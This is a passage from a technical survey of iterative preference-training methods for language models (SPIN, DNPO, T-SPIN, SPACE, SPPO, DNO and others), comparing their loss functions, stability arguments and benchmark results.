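where $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the two gradients cancel and the pair teaches the model nothing.

The theorem is less decisive than it sounds because its proof treats text as a smooth quantity, although a response is a sequence of separate tokens, and because $C$ can be large. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by only one word, but that word is what the model should learn. Similar wording can even help if one response is reliably better, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found with lightly revised copies of a model's own responses.

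The shrinking score gap is probably the more serious problem, because it makes the labels less reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better response 86% of the time when the rewards differ by 1.8, but 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

### Noise in the reference model

To restart SPIN's progress, Yang and colleagues add random noise to the reference model's predictions for the rejected answer. A small trainable layer sets the amount of noise at each token. The policy tries to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers while the noise layer tries to narrow it:

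$$\min_\theta \max_{\theta_\sigma}\ -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \tilde r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \tilde r(y_l) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \tilde\pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward from DPO, $\tilde r$ is the same reward measured against the noisy reference model $\tilde\pi$, and $\theta_\sigma$ stands for the noise layer's weights. A limit and a penalty on the variance keep the noise from overwhelming the text. In practice, the researchers update the policy and the noise layer together at each step, which adds little computation.

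Their explanation for why this works is doubtful. Under DPO, every pair starts the round with a weight of one half, however different the log-probabilities of its two answers are. Their argument fits better later in a round, once the policy has learned to separate the answers and the weights have fallen.

Noise can still strengthen the update. Adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every option lowers the average log-probability of a token by at most $\sigma^2/2$. With a variance of 0.1, a 200-token answer loses up to 10 units of log-probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, that could raise the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.73. In effect, the policy needs a wider gap to reach the same loss, which resembles AIPO's requirement for pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly.

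After the warm-up, Yang and colleagues ran three rounds of DNPO on 20,000 prompts. Llama 3.2 3B's average over six benchmarks rose from 51.6% after the warm-up to 52.3%, 52.5% and 52.8%, while with continued SPIN training it stayed between 51.7% and 51.9%. Zephyr 7B's average rose from 59.6% to 61.2% with DNPO but fell to 58.6% with SPIN, slightly below its score before any preference training. The SPIN paper had reported gains on the same six benchmarks in all four of its rounds, using more prompts and changing settings between rounds. Some of SPIN's decline may therefore come from how Yang and colleagues ran it.

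A separate set of tests shows how much each component contributed. For these, the researchers started every round from a SPIN-trained Zephyr model, so the gains don't build on one another:

| Gain over SPIN in the average score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Trainable noise only | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Both | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

Noise helped at least as much as correcting the labels in every round. Noise of a fixed size gave gains of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 points, so the trainable layer helped. In the same paper, a version of SPIN that mixes responses from the two preceding generations scored 57.4%, lower than the model had scored before preference training, so more varied data alone didn't prevent the stall.

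### Rejected responses from the first model

Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap between the two responses from both ends. It takes rejected responses from the past and chosen ones from a preview of the next model. Each round uses 5,000 prompts and works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores all of them.
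2. The current model's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of all 14 responses becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more responses, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen response, it takes its place.
5. The current model trains on the improved pairs, and the developer discards the future model.

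Each round of Wang and colleagues' method takes two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested a version without the future model. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against a fixed GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval-2, as judged by GPT-4o.

| DPO runs completed | Self-rewarding | Older rejected responses only | Older rejected responses and future model |
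|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.6% | – |
| 2 | 15.7% | 19.7% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 27.2% | – |
| 4 | 19.7% | 29.1% | 29.4% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the older rejected responses. After four DPO runs, the future model adds only 0.3 points, or 2.2 points after correcting for length (27.9% against 25.7%). But it needs half as many prompts to reach that result, which matters if prompts are scarce.

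The older responses make little difference in the first round, when the current model is still the initial model, but their advantage grows as the current model becomes less like the initial one. This agrees with the Dr. SoW results on checkpoints, but here the researchers also trained on the resulting pairs over several rounds.

The method did much less for the largest model. With Llama 3.1 70B, it raised the win rate from 32.9% to 33.7%, and the length-corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B gained the most, going from 18.1% to 35.9%. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on tests with known answers. Its GSM8K accuracy was 53.0% before preference training, 55.0% after four rounds of self-rewarding and 56.3% after two rounds of the new method.

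Wang and colleagues tested five models that judged themselves, and also ran Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of an external judge called AutoJ. The second round of training raised the plain win rate in all seven cases but lowered the length-corrected win rate in four. In the worst case, with the larger AutoJ as judge, the plain win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4% while the corrected one fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. The models seem to have won more often partly by writing longer responses.

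Taking rejected responses from the initial model may encourage habits to grow. Any habit the model has picked up since the start will tend to be more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whether or not the habit improves a response. The method carries the weights over from round to round, like the DPO runs in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow, although it also scores each response. When Llama 3.1 8B judged itself, its average answer grew from 1,324 characters before preference training to 2,063 after two rounds, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

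### A third response for comparison

Triplet self-play, or T-SPIN, also goes back to the initial model but keeps SPIN's dataset answers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, a different team from the one behind Temporal Self-Rewarding, use three responses to each prompt: the dataset's answer $y$, the current model's answer $y'$ and the initial model's answer $y_0$. The loss is

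$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\lambda$ the weight of the second comparison. The first term ranks the dataset's answer above the current model's, and the second ranks the current model's answer above the initial model's. The researchers set $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, except in the first round, when the current model is the initial model and $\lambda$ is zero.

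The second term is meant to prevent instability. If the current model reproduces the dataset's answer word for word, SPIN's loss is the same for every policy, so it can't guide training. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparison with $y_0$ still can. The initial model generates its answers only once, so this adds little computation.

T-SPIN also drops the reference model and trains directly on the probabilities of the responses. SPIN rewards a dataset answer for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, which doesn't guarantee that it becomes more probable than the model's own answer. In one round of SPIN, nearly half of the dataset's answers had a higher reward than the model's own answers but a lower probability.

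In theory, T-SPIN can change a model that already matches the dataset. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, and the dataset and the current model both give the first one 80% of the time. SPIN would leave the model unchanged because the two distributions match. T-SPIN's first term, however, is lowest when both answers are equally likely, because the dataset and the current model favour the first answer to the same degree. If the initial model gave each answer half the time, solving a T-SPIN round exactly would cut the first answer's probability from 80% to 54%. Real training stops long before that point, so T-SPIN's stability depends on small updates as well as on the loss.

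In practice, it was stable for the five rounds that Wang and colleagues ran. They started from the SFT version of Zephyr 7B, which averaged 38.6% on ten benchmarks, and used 50,000 prompts:

| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without the initial model's answers | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| 2 | 39.8% | 39.5% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 41.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| 4 | 40.9% | 41.6% | 43.2% |
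| 5 | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.5% |

The third response added about 1.7 points by the end. In the second round, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 36.2% to 29.9% without it and rose to 40.6% with it. No benchmark score fell by more than 0.4 points from one round to the next under T-SPIN. Under SPIN, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 4.2 points over the last two rounds.

However, nearly 90% of the gain in the average over the starting model comes from two benchmarks. IFEval rose from 2.8% to 31.1% and GSM8K from 25.9% to 40.7%. SFT on the full set of about 200,000 examples reached an average of 42.0%, with a higher GSM8K score (42.3%) but a much lower IFEval score (19.3%).

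T-SPIN has no judge. Instead, it assumes that on every prompt, the dataset's answer is at least as good as the current model's, and the current model's answer is at least as good as the initial model's. Yang and colleagues had already tested the first assumption with the same dataset and found that it failed on up to 30% of prompts. Under the second assumption, every negative flip since the start of training produces a wrong label, which the prompt gets again in each round unless the model recovers by itself.

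### Labels that change during training

The methods described so far fix each label before a round begins. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) introduces POWER-DL, which lets labels change while the model trains. It addresses errors that arise when a response appears in few comparisons. A poor response can beat a better one by luck in its only comparison.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that a small KL divergence from the initial model doesn't prevent this. They construct a case with three possible responses in which the initial model is already the best available. Regardless of $\beta$, there is at least about a 10% chance that unlucky labels lead DPO to lower the model's reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

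In their method, each pair has a label $l$ that starts at 1, meaning full trust in the recorded winner. The loss mixes the two possible rankings:

$$l\,\ell(y_w, y_l) + (1-l)\,\ell(y_l, y_w)$$

After each step, the label moves part of the way towards the policy's own opinion,

$$l \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l + \gamma\,\sigma(d)$$

where $d$ measures how strongly the policy favours the recorded winner and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The main part of $d$ is the difference between the responses' average log-probabilities per token. Once $l$ equals $\sigma(d)$, the pair no longer changes the policy.

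The label and the policy therefore move towards each other, and how often the pair appears determines which moves further. In the paper's simplified setting, let $a$ be the learning rate multiplied by the pair's share of the data. If the same response always wins, $d$ can rise by at most $a/\gamma$. A rare pair with $a = \gamma/10$ moves the policy's preference from 50% to only 51%, and the label moves the rest of the way. A common pair with $a = 10\gamma$ moves the preference from 50% to 84%.

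POWER-DL gradually reduces the influence of a label that contradicts the policy unless the rest of the data supports that label, whereas plain DPO gives such a pair more weight.

The analysis gives each response its own parameter. In language-model data, almost every pair of texts appears only once, so support for a label has to come from similar pairs through shared weights. If source-based labels are mostly wrong in one subject, such as law, they will reinforce one another and the policy will learn them. In repeated training, the policy's preferences at the start of a round also come from earlier rounds, so an old mistake can override a correct but unusual label.

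In the main experiments, Llama 3 8B models were trained for one round with each method in each of four settings. POWER-DL combines a changed objective with dynamic labels. Adding the labels raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval-2 by 2.0 to 3.6 points, and the full method beat DPO by 4.5 to 13.0 points. With the HelpSteer2 preference data, DPO lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 37.1% to 32.5%, whereas POWER-DL maintained or improved accuracy in all four settings. An appendix extends the experiments to iterative training, but these single-round results cannot show whether dynamic labels prevent a slow decline.

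### Checking judgements against each other

Other methods still use the model as its own judge but give less weight to its labels when its judgements conflict. *CREAM* (2025) compares how successive versions of a model rank the same responses and weakens the labels when the rankings differ. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares the grades a model writes when asked to act as a judge with the same model's implicit reward from DPO.

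How much this helps depends on whether the two judgements are wrong on different pairs. If each is wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and only 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If their errors are exactly the same, they agree on every pair, and 20% of the labels are still wrong. Two versions of one model are likely to share many biases, such as a preference for long answers, and their agreement would make labels that reflect those biases look reliable.

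A *soft label* records uncertainty directly. Instead of marking one response as chosen, a preference model gives a probability $q$ that it is better, and the loss becomes

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)$$

This loss is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is a gap of 0.4 for a 60% preference and 4.6 for a 99% preference. With an ordinary label, widening the gap always lowers the loss. Conservative DPO works the same way as soft labels but uses one value of $q$ for the whole dataset. A separate value for each pair can account for close calls, as long as the preference model's probabilities are accurate. If the model gives the wrong answer a 99% probability of being better, a soft label is hardly safer than an ordinary one.

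In tests of soft labels from a separate preference model, iterative DPO reached a 72.69% win rate when that model judged the responses and 66.76% when the policy judged its own. This comparison changes the judge, so it doesn't show how much the soft labels contributed.

A higher win rate from using an outside judge can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with the larger AutoJ in ordinary self-rewarding, the uncorrected win rate after four rounds rose from 19.7% to 28.9%, about as much as their own method had gained by changing the pairs. After correction for length, the win rates were almost the same, at 19.9% with self-judging and 19.6% with AutoJ.

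### What each method has to trust

| Method | How it decides which response is better | When it fails | Rounds of preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNPO | Scores from GPT-4o-mini | The outside judge prefers confident invention or another fault | 1 of SPIN, then 3 |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | Scores from the current model | The model overrates habits it has recently acquired | 2, with two DPO runs in each |
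| T-SPIN | Source of the response | The usual order of quality is reversed on some kinds of prompt | 5 |
| POWER-DL | Recorded label, adjusted towards the policy's opinion | Many similar labels are wrong, or the policy is already wrong | 1 in the main experiments |

DNPO assumes the least about the model being trained, because its labels come from a stronger outside judge. This makes it harder to use for frontier models, whose developers may have no stronger judge. T-SPIN skips judging but cannot detect a bad label. Temporal Self-Rewarding requires the model to grade reliably even as its style changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method stops working if ordinary self-rewarding brings no improvement.

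The main results for these four methods don't include the number of prompts for which a round made the response worse. Yang and colleagues come closest by reporting losses as well as wins. By the third round, GPT-4o-mini preferred DNPO's response to SPIN's on 57.5% of prompts and SPIN's on 28.1%. But this compares two methods at the same stage of training, and GPT-4o-mini also labelled DNPO's training pairs. Comparing DNPO's third-round responses with its second-round responses would have shown how many got worse.

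The same gap affects the most stable results. T-SPIN's GSM8K accuracy stayed between 40.6% and 40.7% in each of the last four rounds. The model may have solved the same problems every time, or each round may have lost about as many correct answers as it gained.

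## Can the reference model, the weights or the objective keep repeated training stable?

A developer can also keep the same preference pairs and change how the model learns from them. One option is to change the reference model, which in standard iterative DPO is the previous round's policy.

### A reference model merged from past rounds

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, build the reference from all the models trained so far. These models have the same architecture and a common origin, so it makes sense to average their weights:

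$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\theta_t, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights of the model after round $t$. A short extra training step sets the shares $\alpha_t$. It adjusts them so that the merged model gives the chosen responses in the preference data more probability relative to the rejected ones. The past models stay frozen, so this step trains only one number per model. Without a further term it tends to put all the weight on one model, so Fu and Xue add a bonus for spreading the weight. The merged model serves only as the reference, and the final product is still the last round's policy.

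Merging slows the build-up of errors. For small changes, averaging weights is roughly the same as averaging log-probabilities. Suppose a quirk in the labels adds the same amount to the log-odds of a flawed answer in every round, and training solves each round exactly. Under standard iterative DPO, the total after $n$ rounds is $n$ times that amount. If the reference is an equal average of all the models, including the SFT model, the total is $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$ times that amount. The quirk that multiplied the odds by 1.5 in each round would then multiply them by about 2.3 over four rounds, instead of about five. But the sum has no upper limit, so merging only delays the problem. It also slows learning from correct rewards by just as much.

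Fu and Xue tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds. In the later rounds, the current policy generated new responses and UltraRM-13B, a reward model, ranked them. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's response to the SFT model's. The first round is the same for both methods because the SFT model is the only reference available.

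| Labels swapped | Round 1, both methods | Standard DPO, round 2 | Standard DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

With 30% of labels swapped, TPMM-DPO finished at 58.9% and standard DPO at 53.2%. Standard DPO was at 55.4% after its second round, so stopping it there would have narrowed the gap to 3.5 points. With 50% swapped, the labels are random, and no choice of reference model can supply the missing information. With 70% swapped, most labels are wrong, and both methods got worse in every round, though TPMM-DPO declined more slowly.

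Protection from noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because merging gained 6.9 points when no labels were swapped and only 5.7 when 30% were swapped. UltraRM and GPT-4.1-nano presumably disagree on some responses, so even the unswapped labels contain errors when GPT-4.1-nano is the judge. A slower-moving reference may keep the policy from exploiting those disagreements.

TPMM-DPO has a smaller lead over other methods. At 10% noise, the corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes exactly this kind of random swap, reached 65.9%. It achieved about 70% of TPMM-DPO's gain over standard DPO without merging any models. An equal average of past models reached 63.7%, so learning the shares seems to matter. However, Fu and Xue tried six strengths for the bonus that spreads the weight. The results ranged from 63.0% to 68.4%, and their headline result is the best of the six.

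Random swaps are also easier to handle than consistent errors. If the labels are consistently wrong on law questions, averaging the rounds keeps the error. The shares come from the same labels, so the extra training step would favour whichever past model had learned the errors best.

### Averaging the policy itself

Google DeepMind researchers had already used weight averaging in repeated training. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, trained policies with reinforcement learning and averaged weights at three points:

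1. During training, the reference model was a moving average of the policy's own recent weights.
2. They trained several policies separately from the same starting point and merged them into one.
3. They moved the merged model part of the way back towards the starting weights.

The result became the starting point for the next round. TPMM-DPO averages only the reference model, while WARP also averages the model that the developer keeps. WARP's second step can cancel errors that differ between training runs, but not errors that all the runs learn from a shared reward model. The third step is a milder version of restarting from the SFT model, and it gives up some of the round's gains to undo some of the round's damage.

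### SPACE: a separate target for each response

Another approach is to change the loss. SPIN trains only on the gap between the dataset's answer and the model's own. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, whose team overlaps with the one behind T-SPIN, give each answer its own target. They use noise-contrastive estimation, a technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from artificial ones. With one generated answer per dataset answer, the loss is

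$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big) + \log\sigma\big(-r(y')\big)\big], \qquad r(u) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid x)}{\pi_t(u \mid x)}$$

where $y$ is the dataset's answer, $y'$ is the current model's answer, and $\pi_t$ is the current model. The first term raises the probability of the dataset's answer, and the second lowers the probability of the model's own. SPIN's loss, like plain DPO's, depends only on $r(y) - r(y')$, and in Wang and colleagues' SPIN run the dataset's answers lost probability during training. Under SPACE they gained it.

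When the model reproduces the dataset's answer exactly, SPIN's loss provides no training signal, but SPACE's loss is lowest at $r = 0$, which keeps the answer's probability unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution to each round is the dataset's distribution, and that a model stays at this distribution once it reaches it.

SPIN's exact solution suggests a second cause of instability. When a prompt has two possible answers, each round multiplies the difference between the model's log-odds and the dataset's by $1 - 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is −9, so the model overshoots the dataset's log-odds and ends up nine times as far away on the other side. If the dataset gives the first answer 60% of the time and the model gives it 50% of the time, one exact round takes the model to 98% and the next takes it to almost zero. Exact SPACE training takes the model to 60% and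 keeps it there. Real training takes much smaller steps, so this example shows a tendency rather than how SPIN behaves in practice.

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for five rounds on 50,000 prompts. They compared SPACE with SPIN and with self-play versions of two other gap-based losses, IPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model. Before these rounds, the model averaged 48.42% on ten benchmarks.

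| Round | SPIN | IPO version | SimPO version | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.51% | 48.54% | 49.11% | 50.18% |
| 2 | 47.82% | 48.13% | 49.33% | 51.48% |
| 3 | 49.33% | 48.24% | 48.83% | 51.83% |
| 4 | 48.61% | 48.45% | 48.52% | 52.03% |
| 5 | 48.57% | 48.42% | 49.36% | 52.43% |

SPACE improved in every round. The evidence is weaker for Wang and colleagues' claim that the gap-based methods peak and then decline. SPIN's average fell, rose and fell again, and nearly three-quarters of its drop after the third round came from GSM8K. The IPO version's average hardly changed. The SimPO version's average declined after the second round, and its apparent recovery in the last round is probably due to a misprint. The last-round average includes a score of 39.40% on MMLU-Pro, where every other result in the comparison is between 29% and 32%. If the correct score is 29.40%, the average would be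 48.36%.

About three-quarters of SPACE's gain came from GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA. Generating three or seven answers for each dataset answer helped in the first two rounds, but by the third round all three versions scored about 51.8%. Fresh answers mattered more, as extra passes over the first round's data never matched the model's score after a second round with new answers.

Like SPIN, SPACE removes any advantage the model has over the dataset. If 60% of the dataset's answers to a type of question are right and 90% of the model's are, exact training would lower the model's accuracy to 60% and keep it stable there.

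### A policy that no rival beats

SPACE needs a dataset of good answers. The game-theoretic approach needs only a judge that can compare two responses. It treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the judge picks a winner. The goal is the Nash equilibrium

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Pr(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x)\big]$$

where $\Pr(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x)$ is the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. At the equilibrium, no rival wins more than half the time on average. This definition still works when the judge's preferences are circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, no single response is best, but a policy that gives each a third of the time can't be beaten.

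Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, and Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from the same ideal update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\Pr(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

This is the loop that Chen and colleagues analysed for IPO, with the reference and the samples both fully refreshed and $\eta$ as the size of the step. (Rosset and colleagues write $1/\eta$ where Wu and colleagues write $\eta$.)

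The two methods approximate the update differently. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them. For the best and the worst response, training then minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2$$

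where $\hat P(y)$ is the response's average win rate against the five samples. A response that wins more than half the time should become more likely, and one that wins less than half should become less likely. Like SPACE, SPPO therefore sets a separate target for each response.

Three rounds of SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2 from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and then 28.5%. Iterative DPO with the same data and judge reached 23.8%, 24.2% and then 22.3%. On six benchmarks with known answers, the SPPO model's average score improved at first but slipped from 66.75% to 66.40% in the third round. When SPPO was applied to Llama 3 8B, the average rose in every round.

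### Learning from a teacher that the student overtakes

The full version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) trains the policy to match the differences between responses' win rates. The version that Rosset and colleagues ran is a form of iterative DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote five responses and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then scored all six, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score for training. They also mixed in some pairs from earlier rounds to keep new policies from falling back into bad behaviour.

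The DNO experiments also test source-based labels. The policy, a 7B model called Orca-2.5, began with a 7.0% win rate on AlpacaEval-2, and three rounds of DNO raised this to 25.0%. SPIN, which always marks the teacher's response as chosen, reached only 16.1%. A version of DNO that used GPT-4 Turbo's scores but kept only pairs that the teacher had won reached 19.2%. By the third round, the policy's responses averaged 5.25 out of 6 and the teacher's only 4.59, so marking the teacher's response as better would often have been wrong. These scores may not be entirely reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo was both the teacher and the grader, and its marks for its own unchanged responses fell as the policy improved.

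In a larger experiment with six rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 9.0% after the first round to 33.1%. The score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, peaked at 7.42 after the second round and ended at 6.97. Rosset and colleagues warn that an error in a critical step, such as the scoring, carries over into later rounds and can only be fixed by going back to the round that introduced it.

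### What the guarantees cover

Wu and colleagues prove that, under their ideal update, a mixture of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. To use that mixture, a developer would have to keep every model and pick one at random for each request. The last policy alone has no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues showed that when preferences are circular, the last policy can keep cycling even while the mixture settles.

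The mixture may also need a huge number of rounds. With the best choice of $\eta$, the proof implies that a rival's win rate against the mixture on a given prompt is at most

$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{K}{T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $K$ is the KL divergence of the rival from the starting model. Take a rival that always gives one response, to which the starting model assigned a log-probability of −100. Then $K = 100$, and holding the rival to 55% takes 40,000 rounds.

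The theorem also requires a small step size, but Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000. At that setting, a response that beat all four of the others has a target 400 units of log-probability above its current value. Most responses can't rise that far, because no log-probability can exceed zero. Training therefore stops well short of the target, and the experimental results have to be judged without the theorem's support.

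Rosset and colleagues offer a different guarantee, which they call monotonic improvement. Each exact update beats the previous policy by at least a computable margin:

$$\Pr(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]$$

with $\eta$ as in the update above. This compares each policy only with the one before it, so it doesn't rule out circling. Rosset and colleagues recommend keeping the round that does best on held-out data.

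### Better on average, worse on some prompts

Both guarantees are about averages over prompts. A guarantee that the new policy wins at least half the time holds even in the split case, where it always loses on 40% of prompts. A guarantee that the policy is close to the equilibrium is stronger, but still allows it to do badly on some prompts. If no rival can win more than 52% of comparisons on average, a rival could still win every comparison on 40 of 1,000 prompts and half the comparisons on the rest.

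The ideal update would do better than the stated guarantee. It maximises the win rate on each prompt separately, minus a penalty for moving. A policy that doesn't move scores exactly one half, so the solution must win at least half the time on every prompt. This would rule out the split case, at least by the judge's own preferences.

Real training loses this property because one network has to serve every prompt. Rosset and colleagues bound the squared total variation distance between the trained policy and the ideal one, again averaged over prompts. Total variation distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never give the same response. An average squared distance of 0.01 could mean a distance of 0.1 on every prompt, or a distance of 0 on 99% of prompts and 1 on the rest.

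Responses to some prompts got worse in experiments even as win rates rose. In Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO runs, third-round responses beat second-round responses 60.8% of the time as judged by PairRM, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 40.0% to 32.3%, so at least 7.6% of the problems were negative flips. SPPO's third-round responses beat its second-round responses 57.7% of the time, but its GSM8K accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Three rounds of DNO raised the average over six benchmarks from 65.2% to 67.5% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 63.5% to 54.2%.

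These declines don't contradict the theory, because PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo judged responses to general instructions, and a policy can win more of those comparisons while getting worse at arithmetic. FlipGuard at least checks for declines on individual prompts.

### A fixed anchor in the game

More recent work has added a fixed reference to the game. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply the idea to models that generate images from text. In the notation used above, their update is

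$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\big(\eta\,\Pr(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the earlier update, and at $\gamma = 1$ the reference never changes. Hu and colleagues explain that staying close to the previous policy makes training more stable, while staying close to the original model limits reward hacking.

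This is the partly refreshed reference from Chen and colleagues' analysis, with their $\alpha$ equal to $1 - \gamma$. In their example with 60% circular preferences and a step size of 5, giving the fixed reference a 5% share is enough to make a policy near the equilibrium settle there. The fixed share also limits the policy's total movement, including movement that would improve it.

In practice, Hu and colleagues replace the win rates with a logistic loss on single pairs, much as DPO does. They present the method as a way to avoid the Bradley–Terry model, but this loss fits Bradley–Terry rewards to the comparisons, which partly brings back the model their theory removed. They report that the method beat earlier preference methods on two Stable Diffusion models.

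### Training against an improver

Two objectives from 2024 aim at robustness more directly. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, train a model to write responses that are hard to improve. Their objective pairs the policy $\pi$ with an improver $\pi^\dagger$, which sees the prompt and the policy's response $y_1$ and writes a revision $y_2$:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi^\dagger}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

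The improver is trained to write a better response than the policy's, and the policy is trained to keep that improvement small. One language model can serve as both, since the improver only needs the policy's response added to its prompt.

"Robust" here means that the exact solution doesn't depend on which model wrote the training responses, as long as the data covers them. This matters in iterative alignment, where every round changes the mix of responses. The solution still depends on the reference and the penalty, and it isn't always the right one. In the earlier example, A narrowly beats both B and C, but B beats C 90% of the time. If the reference gives all three equal probability, solving the objective with $\beta = 0.2$ gives 38% A, 50% B and 12% C, so B still leads. With $\beta = 0.02$, A leads B by 54% to 46%.

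Choi and colleagues tested the method on summaries of news articles, a different kind of text from the model's training data. The model revised its own summaries five times, with no further training between revisions. The final summaries beat human-written ones 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more often than DPO's.

### Training for stochastic dominance

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, train for first-order stochastic dominance, where one distribution is at least as likely as another to reach any given threshold. Their method, AOT, compares the implicit rewards of all the chosen responses in a batch with those of all the rejected ones. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost. For single numbers the solution is simple: sort both lists and match them by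 rank. If $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, one version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1 + e^{-(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)})}\Big)$$

The chosen responses dominate when every sorted gap is at least zero and at least one is positive. The method doesn't need two responses to the same prompt, so it can also learn from separate collections of good and bad responses.

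Here is how the loss treats a batch of four prompts, compared with DPO:

| Prompt | Chosen response's reward | Rejected response's reward | Pair's weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |

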